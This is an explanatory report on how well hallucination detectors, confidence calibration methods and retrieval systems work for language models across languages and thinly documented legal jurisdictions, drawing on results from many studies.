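The detector's performance still fell less than the model's on factual questions, but it fell about as much on the Bengali exams. One likely reason is that a model guessing among four options is sometimes right by luck, and a detector cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones by the model's activity. Mistral-7B scored 26% on the Bengali humanities questions, which is almost pure guessing, and its detector had an AUROC of 0.51.

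The paper's measure of robustness can also mislead, because a detector whose AUROC barely changes can score high even if it never worked. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the change in accuracy and the change in AUROC. SelfCheckGPT was close to useless on Llama-70B's humanities answers in both English (AUROC 0.53) and Bengali (0.52). But accuracy fell by 17 points between the two languages and AUROC by only 1, so the ratio is 17 and the score is 1.23, one of the highest for the exams.

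A detector that works equally well in two languages is still less useful in the one the model knows less well. For example, a detector with an AUROC of about 0.70 might pass 65% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers to English questions about capitals, 77 are right, and the detector would pass about 50 of these along with 8 wrong ones. In Urdu only 26 are right, and it would pass about 17 of these along with 26 wrong ones. A user who trusted every answer the detector passed would be right 86% of the time in English and 40% in Urdu.

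The true accuracy in Urdu is probably somewhat higher than these figures, because the automatic marking sometimes rejected correct names that had variant spellings. A human check of 50 of Llama-70B's Urdu answers on capitals matched the automatic marking only 80% of the time. The questions also came from an English dataset. For example, Llama-70B correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but not in the other three languages. The results are therefore mostly about facts that a model fails to carry over from English, and less about local facts that it never learned.

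### Moving a detector to another language

The detectors in that table had an advantage that many languages could not offer. For each language, Datta and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 marked answers per type of factual question. They then repeated the test with probes trained only on English, and with probes trained on all the languages together. These are the average AUROCs on capitals for a version of the probe that uses the final layer's attention output:

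| Language of the test | Trained on that language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on English did little better than chance in Urdu. Training on all five languages recovered nearly all of the lost performance, but those languages included Urdu.

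The team explains the failure with a simplified case. Suppose one number in the model's activity is around 5 for right answers in English and around −5 for wrong ones, while in Urdu it is around −10 for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. A detector could perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones in either language, but one that learned the English rule would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

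Other studies report more encouraging results, though their tests were easier in some respects. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions, and they kept 96–101% of their AUROC when applied to English ones. However, the translation changed only "Who is" and left the Polish names unchanged. When the English questions were about names the probes had not seen, the Bielik probes still kept at least 98%, but the probes for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74–93%.

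Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, translated the whole question. They trained probes on two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, using only French questions, and tested them in five other languages. These are the results for Qwen3 on a set of short factual questions, with the probe applied at the end of the answer:

| Language of the test | Trained on French | Trained on that language |
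|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The French probe worked about as well in Spanish as one trained on Spanish, and lost the most in Japanese. The amount of text in a language does not fully explain the loss, since English has the most and the probe still lost 0.08 there. Kyriakou and colleagues find that similarity to French matters more, although the Russian result shows this is only a tendency. On questions adapted from exams, the loss in Japanese was much smaller, at 0.07.

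These results may differ from those of Datta and colleagues partly because the probes read different layers. Datta and colleagues used only the final layer, which prepares the next word and so depends heavily on the language. Kyriakou and colleagues let the probe combine all the layers, and found that the middle ones mattered most and that removing some later ones could improve results in a new language. The choice of layer might also explain why the English-trained probes did badly even in German. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same questions. *Shared Doubt* covers only languages with plenty of text, and predicts worse results in languages with less.

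The French probe was also more accurate when it ran after the model had answered. It scored 0.73 in French and 0.57 in Japanese at the end of the question, and 0.82 and 0.64 at the end of the answer. However, an early check can send a doubtful question to a search tool before the model writes anything.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) is the only one of these studies to include a language with very little text in the models' training. It presents a much larger detector, which tracks how a model's activity changes across 32 layers and then combines the outputs of six classifiers, and tests it on two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. On a set of answers called HaluEval, the detector's AUROC with Mistral-7B was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bengali and 0.79 in Amharic. Its margin over guessing was 41% smaller in Amharic than in English. The best rival method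 scored only 0.62 in Amharic.

The detector would probably score lower than this in ordinary use. It judged answers the researchers supplied rather than ones the model had written. In the second dataset, the right answers came from an answer key and the wrong ones from another model, Gemma-2-2B, so the detector could do well partly by recognising Gemma's style. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated everything from English, and the team checked the Amharic only by translating samples back into English. An Amharic speaker's question about Ethiopian law would be a harder case than any in these tests.

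All these probes need a model's hidden states, which outsiders can obtain only if the developer has released the model. Alvi and colleagues point out that their method cannot be applied directly to GPT-4 or Claude. The developers of such models could run probes themselves and show users the results. Everyone else has to rely on sampling or on signs outside the model.

### Counting phrases in the training text

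A more direct approach would be to check how much of a model's training data covers a subject. Kandpal and colleagues showed that accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents, but their method works only for questions about named people, places and things. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tests counting phrases instead, which also works for questions such as "Who said 'I think, therefore I am'?"

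They used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of models from 2023 whose training text is public. The text contains 1.3 trillion tokens, too many to scan for each question, so they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. For each question, they counted how often its sequences of one to five tokens appeared in the training text, and did the same for shorter sequences in the answer.

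On general-knowledge questions, counts of phrases from the question predicted whether the model's answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor. Adding the counts to simple classifiers, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on trivia questions and from 71.2% to 72.8% on questions about a supplied passage.

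The gain was much larger on a third set of questions, from 58.8% to 72.7%. But this test was so small that results varied widely between runs, and a plain cut-off on the model's own probability reached 64.2%. Some of the improvement also seems to have little to do with knowledge. The model sometimes replied with just "Q:", copying the format of the prompt, and phrase counts made these replies easy to spot.

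These weak results are consistent with the findings of Kandpal and colleagues, who compared average accuracy across large groups of questions. Such averages can differ a lot even when the count does little to predict whether any one answer is right. Phrases are also a poor proxy for facts. On the third set of questions, 44% of five-token sequences never appeared in the training text, and many of these were ordinary English. A question can combine common phrases about a fact nobody wrote down, or ask about a well-known fact in words nobody has used before. Very common answers were often wrong too, perhaps because a model falls back on stock phrases.

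Outsiders cannot make these counts for most models because few developers publish their training text, even when they release a model's parameters. A developer could count its own documents before release. If few discuss Guernsey contract law, it could test the model on that subject and publish a warning about its reliability there.

Wikipedia page views are a rough substitute that anyone can look up. They tracked Bielik-11B's accuracy on Polish names well, but they work only for subjects with their own page, which rules out most court fees, by-laws and sections of an Act.

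## Is a model's confidence right within each language and domain, and can it be corrected?

A detector can correctly rank which of a model's answers are more likely to be right and still give them confidence scores that are too high or too low. To correct the scores, a developer has to know the direction and size of the error, which depend on the model, the language and the kind of question.

### Too confident or not confident enough

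Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured confidence in eight families of open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, across more than 100 languages. They used multiple-choice questions and took the probability a model gave to its chosen option as its confidence. On four-option exam questions that people had translated from English, Llama 3's ECE averaged 23.1% in 14 other languages and 4.6% in English. These are some of its results:

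| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 59% | 4.6% | 0.80 |
| Spanish | 52% | 46% | 18.2% | 0.72 |
| German | 44% | 34% | 25.8% | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 43% | 24% | 28.4% | 0.62 |
| Swahili | 32% | 32% | 23.8% | 0.61 |
| Yorùbá | 27% | 29% | 8.2% | 0.58 |

Llama 3 was underconfident in most languages. Its Japanese answers were right 43% of the time, but its average confidence in them was 24%. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language, including English. Its average confidence was 77%, but it got fewer than half of the questions right.

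A blanket rule to lower confidence in small languages would therefore improve one model's calibration and worsen the other's. Subtracting 10 points outside English would bring Aya's confidence closer to its true accuracy, but it would leave Aya's English answers uncorrected and push Llama 3's Japanese confidence down to 14%. The gap in calibration error between English and other languages also varies between models. It was 5.5 points of ECE for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on 119.

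The ECE figures on this test probably exaggerate the contrast. Under the usual definition, ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For Mistral in Bengali, the paper gives a Brier score of 11.7%, which limits ECE to about 34%, but it reports an ECE of 49.7%. Mistral got almost every Bengali question wrong, and such a model would have an ECE near 50% if each confidence band counted equally, however few answers it contained. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, the ECE figures are within the limit and the gap is smaller. Llama 3's ECE there averaged 10.9%, compared with 4.0% in English.

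Even for one model in one language, the direction of the error can change with the form of the question. Zhou and colleagues also had Llama 3 write short factual answers, and measured its confidence as the typical probability of each token it wrote. In Japanese, 18% of these answers were right and the ECE was 45%. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can explain at most 18 points of that error, and most of it must be overconfidence. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, its confidence barely changed with the language. It stayed between 64% and 69% in all seven languages tested, while accuracy ranged from 52% in English to 18% in Japanese. On maths problems, it stayed between 84% and 87%, while accuracy fell from 66% in English to 14% in Bengali.

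### Well calibrated and almost guessing

Yorùbá has the second-lowest ECE of the 15 languages on the exam questions, after English. Yet Llama 3 got only 27% of the Yorùbá questions right, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The ECE was low because the model's confidence was also low, averaging 31.5% for right answers and 28.7% for wrong ones. Because these averages are so close, the model's confidence gave a user little help in choosing which answers to check.

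The same thing happened in many small languages on Belebele. Llama 3's ECE was 2.1% in Lao, half its English figure, but the model answered only 32.5% of the Lao questions correctly, compared with 87.8% of the English ones. A developer who compared languages by ECE alone would conclude that the model was more trustworthy in Lao. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is at or below chance.

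A confidence of 29% on a four-option question is useful to someone who knows that guessing would score 25%. They can take it as a warning against using this model for Yorùbá exam questions in general. No adjustment to the confidence score can show which individual answers to trust, because the model gets too few right.

### A threshold set in English

Models that are larger and newer than the 2024 Llama and Aya models show a more consistent pattern. Their confidence falls outside English, but not far enough. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, in 14 languages. A decision model gives a probability to each possible answer to a fixed question, such as which tool to use or whether a request is harmful. Another program then accepts the most probable answer if its probability is above a threshold.

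For each model, the team found the threshold at which 95% of accepted English answers were right. They then applied it unchanged to the same questions in other languages:

| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
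| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%. A higher threshold can bring it back to 5%, but the program can then accept only 60% of Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English. It accepts fewer because confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.90 in English.

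The error also varies by subject within a language. Averaged over all subjects, overconfidence was 2.7 points greater in Tamil than in English, but on general knowledge it was 8.4 points greater. On reasoning questions, confidence fell about as much as accuracy in most languages. A single correction for Tamil would therefore be too small for knowledge questions and too large for reasoning questions.

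The choice of base model mattered even more. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0. Part of the overconfidence may come from post-training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning on well-documented languages can raise confidence in low-resource languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

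Some systems answer every question with a small model, then send the questions on which its confidence is lowest to a larger one. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of open models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters for the smaller models, 3 to 4 billion for the larger). When half of all questions could go to the larger model, the share sent on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points.

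English speakers were disadvantaged most often. On average, only 44% of English questions reached the larger model, and English accuracy was 1.4 points lower than it would have been with an equal share for each language. Bangla got the smallest share in three of the nine comparisons, so English is not always the most disadvantaged language. Giving each language an equal share removed the imbalance and lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

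Neither approach worked well on knowledge and reasoning questions, where confidence was little better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model could fix (average AUROC 0.51). Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, the small models were wrong 63–86% of the time. These models are far weaker than current chatbots, but the result shows the risk of relying on confidence to decide when to consult a better source.

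### Better confidence from earlier layers

A language model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into word probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and measured the probability of the model's final answer at each one. In English, these probabilities became better calibrated all the way to the last layer, but in most other languages calibration was best somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse.

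The researchers suggest that the later middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, while training on mostly English text shapes the last layer. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on a different mix of languages.

Their correction, called LACE, uses graded questions in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the last one. It averages the probabilities from those layers and can then apply a correction curve fitted to that language. The curve replaces each score with the share of answers around that score that were right. A simpler method, temperature scaling, uses one number to push all probabilities towards or away from the extremes. These are the results on separate exam questions, averaged over languages:

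| Source of the confidence score | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.64 | 24.4% | 0.68 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4% | 0.64 | 15.4% | 0.68 |
| Best single layer | 14.3% | 0.71 | 17.6% | 0.67 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.73 | 11.4% | 0.68 |
| LACE with a curve for each language | 3.1% | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.67 |

Adjusting confidence with a single temperature for all languages helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but could not help Llama 3, whose confidence errors differed between languages. LACE improved only calibration for Aya, but it also made Llama 3 better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which adjusting confidence scores rarely does.

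The comparison gives LACE an advantage because it used a separate curve for each language, while the last layer used one correction for all of them. Some of the improvement may come from treating languages separately rather than from using earlier layers. Du and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each language to their models' ordinary output, using 500 graded questions per language, and this alone cut ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected, leaving the models underconfident.

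LACE helped less when Llama 3 wrote its own answers. Outside English, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 38% to 19% on maths problems but only from 26% to 21% on factual questions. In English, ECE rose by about 3 points on both tasks, so developers would do better to keep using the last layer for English.

Putting a corrected score into words is also a problem. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found significant differences between languages in how hedges express confidence.

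### Right on average, wrong for the small state

Correcting a model's confidence separately for each language still leaves it too high or too low for some subjects and places. Suppose a model answers 1,000 legal questions and marks every answer "80% sure". It gets 82% of the 950 questions about California right, but only 42% of the 50 about a small state. That makes 779 + 21 = 800 right answers, so its stated confidence is exactly right overall but 38 points too high for the small state.

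Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group that the developer names:

share of right answers among those in group g with confidence p = p, for every g and every p

Groups can overlap, so one answer can belong to "small state", "tenancy" and "asked in Spanish" at once. The idea dates from 2018, and Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, brought it to language models. Their basic algorithm starts with any confidence score and a set of graded answers, and patches the score where it is most wrong:

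1. Round all scores to a grid, such as whole percentages.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the difference between the score and the share of answers that were right.
3. Square the difference and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers. Choose the combination with the largest result.
4. Move the scores in that combination by the difference, and round again.
5. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is within a set tolerance.

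In the example, the small state's result is 0.05 × 0.38² = 0.0072 and California's is 0.95 × 0.02² = 0.0004. The algorithm therefore moves the small state's scores from 80% to 42% first, then California's from 80% to 82%. When groups overlap, a patch for tenancy questions can miscalibrate California's scores, so the algorithm has to keep checking. It always finishes, because each patch lowers the Brier score on the graded answers.

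The tolerance can leave large errors in small groups uncorrected. Detommaso and colleagues allow each group an average squared error of up to α divided by the group's share of all answers, where the developer chooses α. With α at 0.01, a state with 5% of the answers may have a squared error of 0.2, or a gap of about 45 points, so the algorithm would stop without correcting the 38-point error. Limiting that state's gap to 5 points requires an α of 0.000125.

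Correcting confidence scores separately for each place also doesn't show which answers are wrong. Every small-state answer in the example now has a score of 42%, so the AUROC within that state is still 0.5. Across both states it rises only to 0.56. The corrected score is useful as a warning about the domain as a whole, because it accurately reflects how often the model is right there.

A confidence score can do well on both measures even if it ignores the answer. In a simulation for *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) built a score that reflected only how hard each question was, and it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A tester can check whether a score responds to the answer by comparing the scores for different answers to the same question.

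### What multicalibration has achieved

Detommaso and colleagues tested four open models from 2023 or earlier, including Mistral-7B, on several sets of questions. Before any correction, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy (the square root of the average squared error) was about 36 points on law questions. A basic correction algorithm cut this to about 21 points. An improved version, which adjusts confidence for larger sets of answers at a time and stops when results on separate data get worse, cut it to about 9.

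But using the same simple rescaling for every topic cut the gap to about 10 points, so most of the error on law was part of a general error that one correction could fix. Grouping by topic is more useful when the errors differ in direction, as Llama 3's did between languages.

The improved version also stops if the next set of answers to patch is too small. This prevents it from fitting chance patterns, but it could leave a place with few graded answers uncorrected. Someone also has to define the groups by hand, which *MCGrad* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to using earlier methods in real products. The paper's method improved ECE for 86% of more than 120 machine-learning models on a company's internal platform.

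Confidence that is right on average within a topic can also be too high for some answers and too low for others. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) looked at 87 answers by Qwen3-8B on computer security to which a topic-based correction had given 70–80% confidence. The average confidence was 76%, and 75% of the answers were right. But in 34 of them, the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options, and only half of those answers were right, compared with 91% of the other 53.

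They therefore also grouped answers by features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. A language model sorted the answers into these groups. Adding them lowered the Brier score by 11–15% compared with topic groups alone on three sets of questions, and by 4.5% on PopQA, which asks about people and things of widely varying popularity. PopQA was the only set on which topic groups alone did better than reasoning groups alone. This may mean that the topic matters more when a question depends on a rare fact, though one dataset and one small model are weak evidence.

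Unlike a correction by place, grouping answers by the model's reasoning can separate two answers about the same state's law. It would not catch a wrong section number that the model gave with no sign of doubt.

### How many graded answers does a place need?

All these methods need graded answers to questions like those people will ask. Detommaso and colleagues guarantee calibration only for such questions, and Fedorova and colleagues call the need for representative data the most significant limitation of the approach. A mismatch can weaken the correction. When Zhou and colleagues used reading questions to choose Llama 3's layers for LACE and then applied them to exam questions, ECE fell only from 22% to 16%.

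Few places have enough graded answers even to measure their accuracy well. The 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n answers is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the small state, measured accuracy is 42% on 50 graded answers, so the margin of error is about 14 points and the true accuracy could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 375 answers for a single level of model confidence. If the model's scores fell into five bands, the 50 answers would give about ten per band, with a margin of about 31 points in each. Reducing that to 5 points in every band would take up to about 1,900 answers. Peskoff and colleagues collected the codes of 9,239 American cities and counties, and 375 answers for each would come to about 3.5 million.

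Smaller samples can still be useful for a simpler correction, such as resetting the acceptance threshold for each language. Du and colleagues did this with 50, 200 or 500 graded questions per language, aiming for 95% accuracy. On new questions, the accepted answers were right 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9% of the time, respectively, compared with 92.6% when they used the English threshold. These are averages over 13 languages and 25 models, so chance errors partly cancel out. A developer with 50 questions in one language could do much worse. For LACE, cutting the graded questions from 1,000 to 500 per language had little effect on which layers were chosen, but the choice was much less stable with 100.

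Applying a correction trained in one language to another is risky, even if it still ranks answers well. Kyriakou and colleagues tested their French-trained probe for Qwen3 on Russian exam questions. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.72, not far below the 0.80 of a probe trained on Russian, but its calibration error (ECE) was 0.42 instead of 0.14. Across all their language pairs, calibration carried over best when the model was about equally accurate in both languages, which is unlikely when one of them is thinly documented.

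### Pooling places and hiding the weakest

A developer with ten graded answers from one county can combine them with evidence from similar counties. Suppose the model's error rate in those counties averages 30%, and the developer gives this average the weight of 20 answers, which is the same as adding 6 errors in 20. In the new county, 6 of 10 answers are wrong. The pooled estimate is:

(6 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 40%

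The local answers alone give an error rate of 60%, but a sample of ten could easily be unrepresentative. The pooled estimate lies between the local rate and the average, and moves towards the local rate as the number of local answers grows. With 60 errors in 100 local answers, it would be 55%.

In the usual statistical model, using a weight of 20 means assuming that counties' error rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, so a true rate of 60% would be extremely rare. Real differences can be larger, as in the three-city study, where the error rates for two Australian acts were 39% and 100%.

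Pooling underestimates the error rate of the weakest place when that place is unlike the others and has few graded answers. If the county's true error rate is 60%, an estimate of 40% may keep it below the level that triggers a warning. A county with no graded answers gets the average of 30%. Thinly documented places are likely to have the fewest graded answers and the highest error rates, so pooling will tend to make the model look more reliable there than it is.

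A developer can reduce this risk by pooling only places with a similar amount of published law, so that California's lower error rate doesn't make the model's answers about a rural county look more reliable than they are. The developer can also base the warning on the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate. In the example, that range runs from about 24% to 58%, so a system that warns whenever the error rate could exceed 50% would issue a warning.

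### Who can grade the answers?

Grading an answer about a county's noise rules takes someone who can find and read those rules, and grading one in Yorùbá takes a Yorùbá speaker. Translating English questions that already have answers avoids some of this work, but it doesn't cover local law, and the measured accuracy depends on the translator. Du and colleagues gave their models the same questions translated by people and by a language model, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On the Tamil reading test, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with machine translations. A confidence correction based on machine translations would therefore leave models too confident with real Tamil speakers.

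Another option is to have a language model do the grading. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models and had two native speakers per language check 50 answers. The grader agreed with them on about 90% of answers overall. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, where almost all of the grader's mistakes were right answers marked wrong. Such errors would make the corrected confidence too low. All six languages tested have plenty of text. A grader is likely to be less reliable on the law of a small island, because it may lack the same facts as the model it is grading.

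*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to the grader, correcting its confidence where it is systematically biased. This requires a calibration set for the grader, so it can reduce the work of local experts but not replace it. It may be most practical for a model to grade many answers and for a local lawyer or speaker to check a random sample, which would show how often the grader is wrong in that jurisdiction or language.

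Some legal questions have no settled answer to grade a model's reply against. Where Guernsey's courts have not decided a point of contract law, two local lawyers could reasonably grade the same reply differently. A warning that the law is unsettled would then be more accurate than an exact confidence score.

Checking and correcting a model's confidence also has to continue after release. Answer keys can be reused for a new model, but its written answers need new grading, and a change in the law can make an old key wrong. Fedorova and colleagues suggest methods that update the correction as graded answers arrive from real use. Users could supply some of these by reporting errors, though they won't report errors they don't notice, such as a wrong section number.

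### Which place is the question about?

Correcting confidence separately for each place works only if the system knows which place a question concerns. Language is comparatively easy to identify from the user's text. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 20% of the language labels with wrong ones, LACE's expected calibration error for Llama 3 rose only from 6.0% to 6.3%, partly because LACE averages several layers and related languages tend to use many of the same ones.

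Misidentifying the jurisdiction could do more damage, because even a low error rate on questions from a common jurisdiction can produce more mislabelled questions than a rare jurisdiction has correctly labelled ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly assigns 5% of the 950 California questions to the small state, and 20% of the small state's 50 questions to California. It would label 88 questions as small-state, of which 48 are really Californian. About 64% of the answers in that group would be right. If the developer fitted the correction to these labels, people in the small state would see a confidence of 64% when their real chance of a right answer is 42%. The ten small-state questions labelled as Californian would show a confidence of about 82%.

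A user's location is a useful clue to which law applies, but it can point to the wrong one, for instance when someone asks about a flat they rented in another state. American city codes also overlap with state law, so several sets of rules can apply at once. Multicalibration can handle this overlap by placing one question in both a state group and a city group, provided the system identifies both.

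When the place is unclear and the estimates differ a lot, the system could ask the user which place they mean, as Wang and Suresh recommend. If the model is about equally reliable in every likely place, the confidence score does not depend on the reply, although the legal answer still might. If the user doesn't say, the system could show the lowest estimate among the likely places and name the place it assumed.

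## Does looking up sources remove the need for a warning?

A system that looks up the law still needs to warn users when documentation is thin. Retrieval makes the system depend less on what its model remembers and reduces errors, and in one large test it helped most in the less populous American states. But it can only supply text that someone has published and the system has collected, and the model can still misread that text.

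### From question to answer

The system that Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built to answer questions about American state law is a typical example of retrieval. It works in six steps:

1. Collect the documents. Hariri and Ho downloaded the statutes of all 50 states and the regulations of 45, then kept the parts on unemployment insurance.
2. Cut each section into chunks of up to 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 200 tokens, so that a cut is less likely to split a rule in two.
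3. Turn each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Turn the question into numbers in the same way and score every chunk against it: score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …, where the q values come from the question and the d values from the chunk.
5. Take the five chunks with the highest scores and put the full sections they came from into the prompt.
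6. Have the language model write an answer from the prompt.

Thin documentation can cause trouble at almost every step of looking up sources. If a rule is not online, the collection will not contain it, and no later step can make up for that. Even this large collection lacked the regulations of five states.

The search can also miss a text that is in the collection, because places use different words for the same thing. Kansas calls its unemployment insurance law the "Employment Security Act" and Florida calls its own "Reemployment Assistance", so Hariri and Ho had to identify the relevant parts of each state's code by hand.

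Laws in different places can also be worded so similarly that a search returns the wrong one. Many state provisions copy a federal model, so a section from the wrong state can score as highly as one from the right state. A developer can prevent this by labelling each document with the place it covers and searching only the relevant ones, provided the system knows which place the question concerns.

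The text a model looks up may also be out of date, or the model may misread it. For example, Colorado and federal law both count someone as an employer if they employed a person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado but 20 weeks for the federal law, although the two provisions have almost the same wording.

### Commercial legal tools in 2024

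Legal publishers were early to market retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these publishers' tools between March and May 2024 with 202 questions on American law. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

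Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Both hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it answered without looking up sources. The questions were deliberately hard and the products have changed since, so these figures are not an estimate of how often such tools fail today.

The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not statutes or court decisions. It answered 62% of the questions incompletely, by far the highest share, and 19% accurately. Its narrow collection led to many incomplete answers, which is better than many false ones. But roughly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, so a user could not assume that it answered only when it had good sources.

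Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool had fetched with what it wrote, to work out what had probably gone wrong. This is how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. One answer could have several causes:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found poor sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
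| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |

A source did not apply if, for example, it came from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court had overruled it. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real judgment in which Missouri's highest court had struck the law down. Users would learn that the law was no longer in force only if they read the decision.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software added citations after writing the text and left out cases marked as bad law. If so, a feature meant to exclude bad sources also removed the user's best clue that the statement was wrong.

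They also describe a risk that is greater for thinly documented places. When a special rule conflicts with a general one, the model may have seen much more text about the general rule in training and follow it even though the special rule is in the prompt. Retrieval would not necessarily prevent this error, which resembles the case described earlier of a model substituting a better documented place's law.

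### Unemployment insurance in every state

Most of those questions concerned well documented law. Hariri and Ho's test, LaborBench, covers every American state, including small ones. It draws on a US Department of Labor comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which about half a dozen of the department's lawyers spend roughly six months updating. The researchers turned the comparison's tables into questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from federal law, and ran their main tests on those with yes-or-no answers.

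Five models available in 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, had an average accuracy of 54% without documents, little better than tossing a coin. With retrieval, their average rose to 66%.

Retrieval helped much more for some states than for others. Hariri and Ho measured the benefit with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses real rules or reports rules that don't exist. Retrieval raised F1 by 0.05 for California and 0.30 for Idaho. The gain tended to be larger for states with smaller populations (a correlation of −0.40). This may be because people write less about small states, so models learn less about them in training, though population is only a rough proxy for the amount of text.

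Results can still be poor after a large gain. With retrieval, F1 ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Virginia has far more people than Arkansas, so a warning based on population alone would have flagged Arkansas instead of Virginia.

The researchers checked 30 answers by hand to see where the errors arose. The five sections that the search returned included the right one 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. When the model did cite the right section, about a fifth of its answers were still wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that these models failed more often at choosing and reading the text than at finding it. A link to the correct section would therefore have helped users who were prepared to read it, but it would have misled anyone who took it as proof that the answer was right.

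### Newer tools and a faulty answer key

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested three newer tools on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched documents.) Two were the products that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across states. The third was STARA, a research tool that some of these researchers had helped to build.

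STARA adds to each provision the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A keyword filter then narrows the state's code, and a language model evaluates every remaining provision rather than only the five best matches.

| System | Accuracy | Real rules found | Reported rules that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
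| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Of the two commercial products, Westlaw AI reported a rule in most states whether or not one existed, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules that did exist. Some of the difference from STARA may come from how the products accept questions. Westlaw AI allowed only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut much of the context.

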